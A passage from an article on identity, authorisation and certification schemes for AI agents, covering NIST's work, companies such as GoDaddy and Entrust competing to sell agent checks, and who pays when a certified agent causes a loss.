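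NIST has so far asked more questions than it has answered. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it raised the issue of who should issue and revoke agents' keys only in the most general terms, by asking how to "handle key management". It also asked whether an identity should last longer than a single task. NIST accepted comments until 2 April and received more than 600. In October, Booth and three co-authors followed up with the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

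Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes principles under which each agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal permissions that expire and can be revoked. A record that the agent cannot alter would show what it did. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles, and plans demonstrations and a practical guide. It does not propose to run a registry itself. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* favours open protocols and industry-led standards, which leaves much of the design to companies that may profit from it.

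### Companies that sell the checks

GoDaddy helped develop the Agent Name Service and sells the domain names that agents would need in order to register. GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, Sine (2026), compares the service to DNS in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. He argues that without a similar shared system, the market for agents will split into private networks in which each company's agents work best with its preferred merchants and payment providers.

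GoDaddy's interest doesn't make this argument wrong. A shared system that no company controls would make it harder for a large platform to exclude competitors, and companies that already handle domain names have useful experience. But Sine also claims that the service lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Under the current draft, they cannot do so if a change is undeclared. In his example, a supplier buys a procurement agent, keeps its name and software, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's products. The agent's certificate could remain valid throughout.

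Other companies are competing for the same role. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that Innovation Labs, part of the domain registry operator Identity Digital, has proposed DNSid, an identity system also based on domain names. Entrust, which has sold its public web certificate business, runs a programme to develop identity and permission checks for agents. Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks* quotes Entrust's argument that companies need to trust what agents do across different partners and systems before they can use them widely. Such companies can pay for engineers and support that a volunteer project might struggle to provide.

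An open standard gives customers some protection because they can change suppliers without rebuilding everything. It can also create business for the company that wrote it. Proof, an identity company, has published an open protocol for checking who authorised an agent, and offers the first live service that meets the protocol's requirements, according to Biometric Update's *'Age of agentics' prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. Sellers of certificates and scores have a stronger conflict of interest if the agents' providers pay them, because they may lose a customer by giving a bad result. The conflict would be weaker if clients paid instead, but each client would prefer to let the others pay.

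### Who pays when a certified agent does harm

Suppose a review agent with a valid certificate misses a clause, and the company loses 50,000 dollars on the contract it then signs. The company normally bears that loss first, because it is still bound to the supplier. It may have a claim against the review provider, but the provider's terms could limit compensation to the 20-dollar price of the review.

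A claim against the assessor would be harder to win. If the assessor certified that the agent's failure rate was probably below 5 per cent, one missed clause would not make the certificate false. The company would probably have to show that the assessor tested carelessly or invented results, and that the assessor owed a duty to clients who had not paid it. The registry promised even less, and did its job if it correctly confirmed who operates the agent, however bad the agent's review was.

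Existing law partly covers certifiers' liability. Under the EU's rules on electronic identification, companies that issue certificates for websites and signatures can be liable for damage they cause by negligently breaking those rules, and the most strictly regulated ones have to prove that they were not negligent. But these rules cover whether a certificate is sound, not whether its holder does good work. A closer comparison is the French breast implant scandal, in which a German company had certified the quality system of a manufacturer that filled implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court left it to national law whether the certifier owed patients compensation, and national courts disagreed.

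Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the official schemes have not supplied one. RIA's project still has to define who is responsible for what. The Chinese ministry's summary covers how to suspend an agent but not how to compensate anyone it has harmed.

Contracts can settle some questions in advance. The American Arbitration Association, which resolves commercial disputes, has helped launch the Legal Context Protocol. According to Biometric Update, the protocol lets agents find and verify a deal's terms, governing law and dispute procedure. This would help the company and the review provider if they disagreed. It would not by itself bind an assessor or a translation agent further down the chain that had never accepted the terms.

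Making assessors pay for every loss would give them a strong reason to test carefully, but it would also turn them into insurers. If a certified agent made a 50,000-dollar mistake in one contract in 1,000, its assessor would owe an average of 50 dollars per contract, more than twice the price of the review. Holding assessors liable only for careless or dishonest testing would be much cheaper, but the company would have to pay for mistakes that a competent test could not have predicted.
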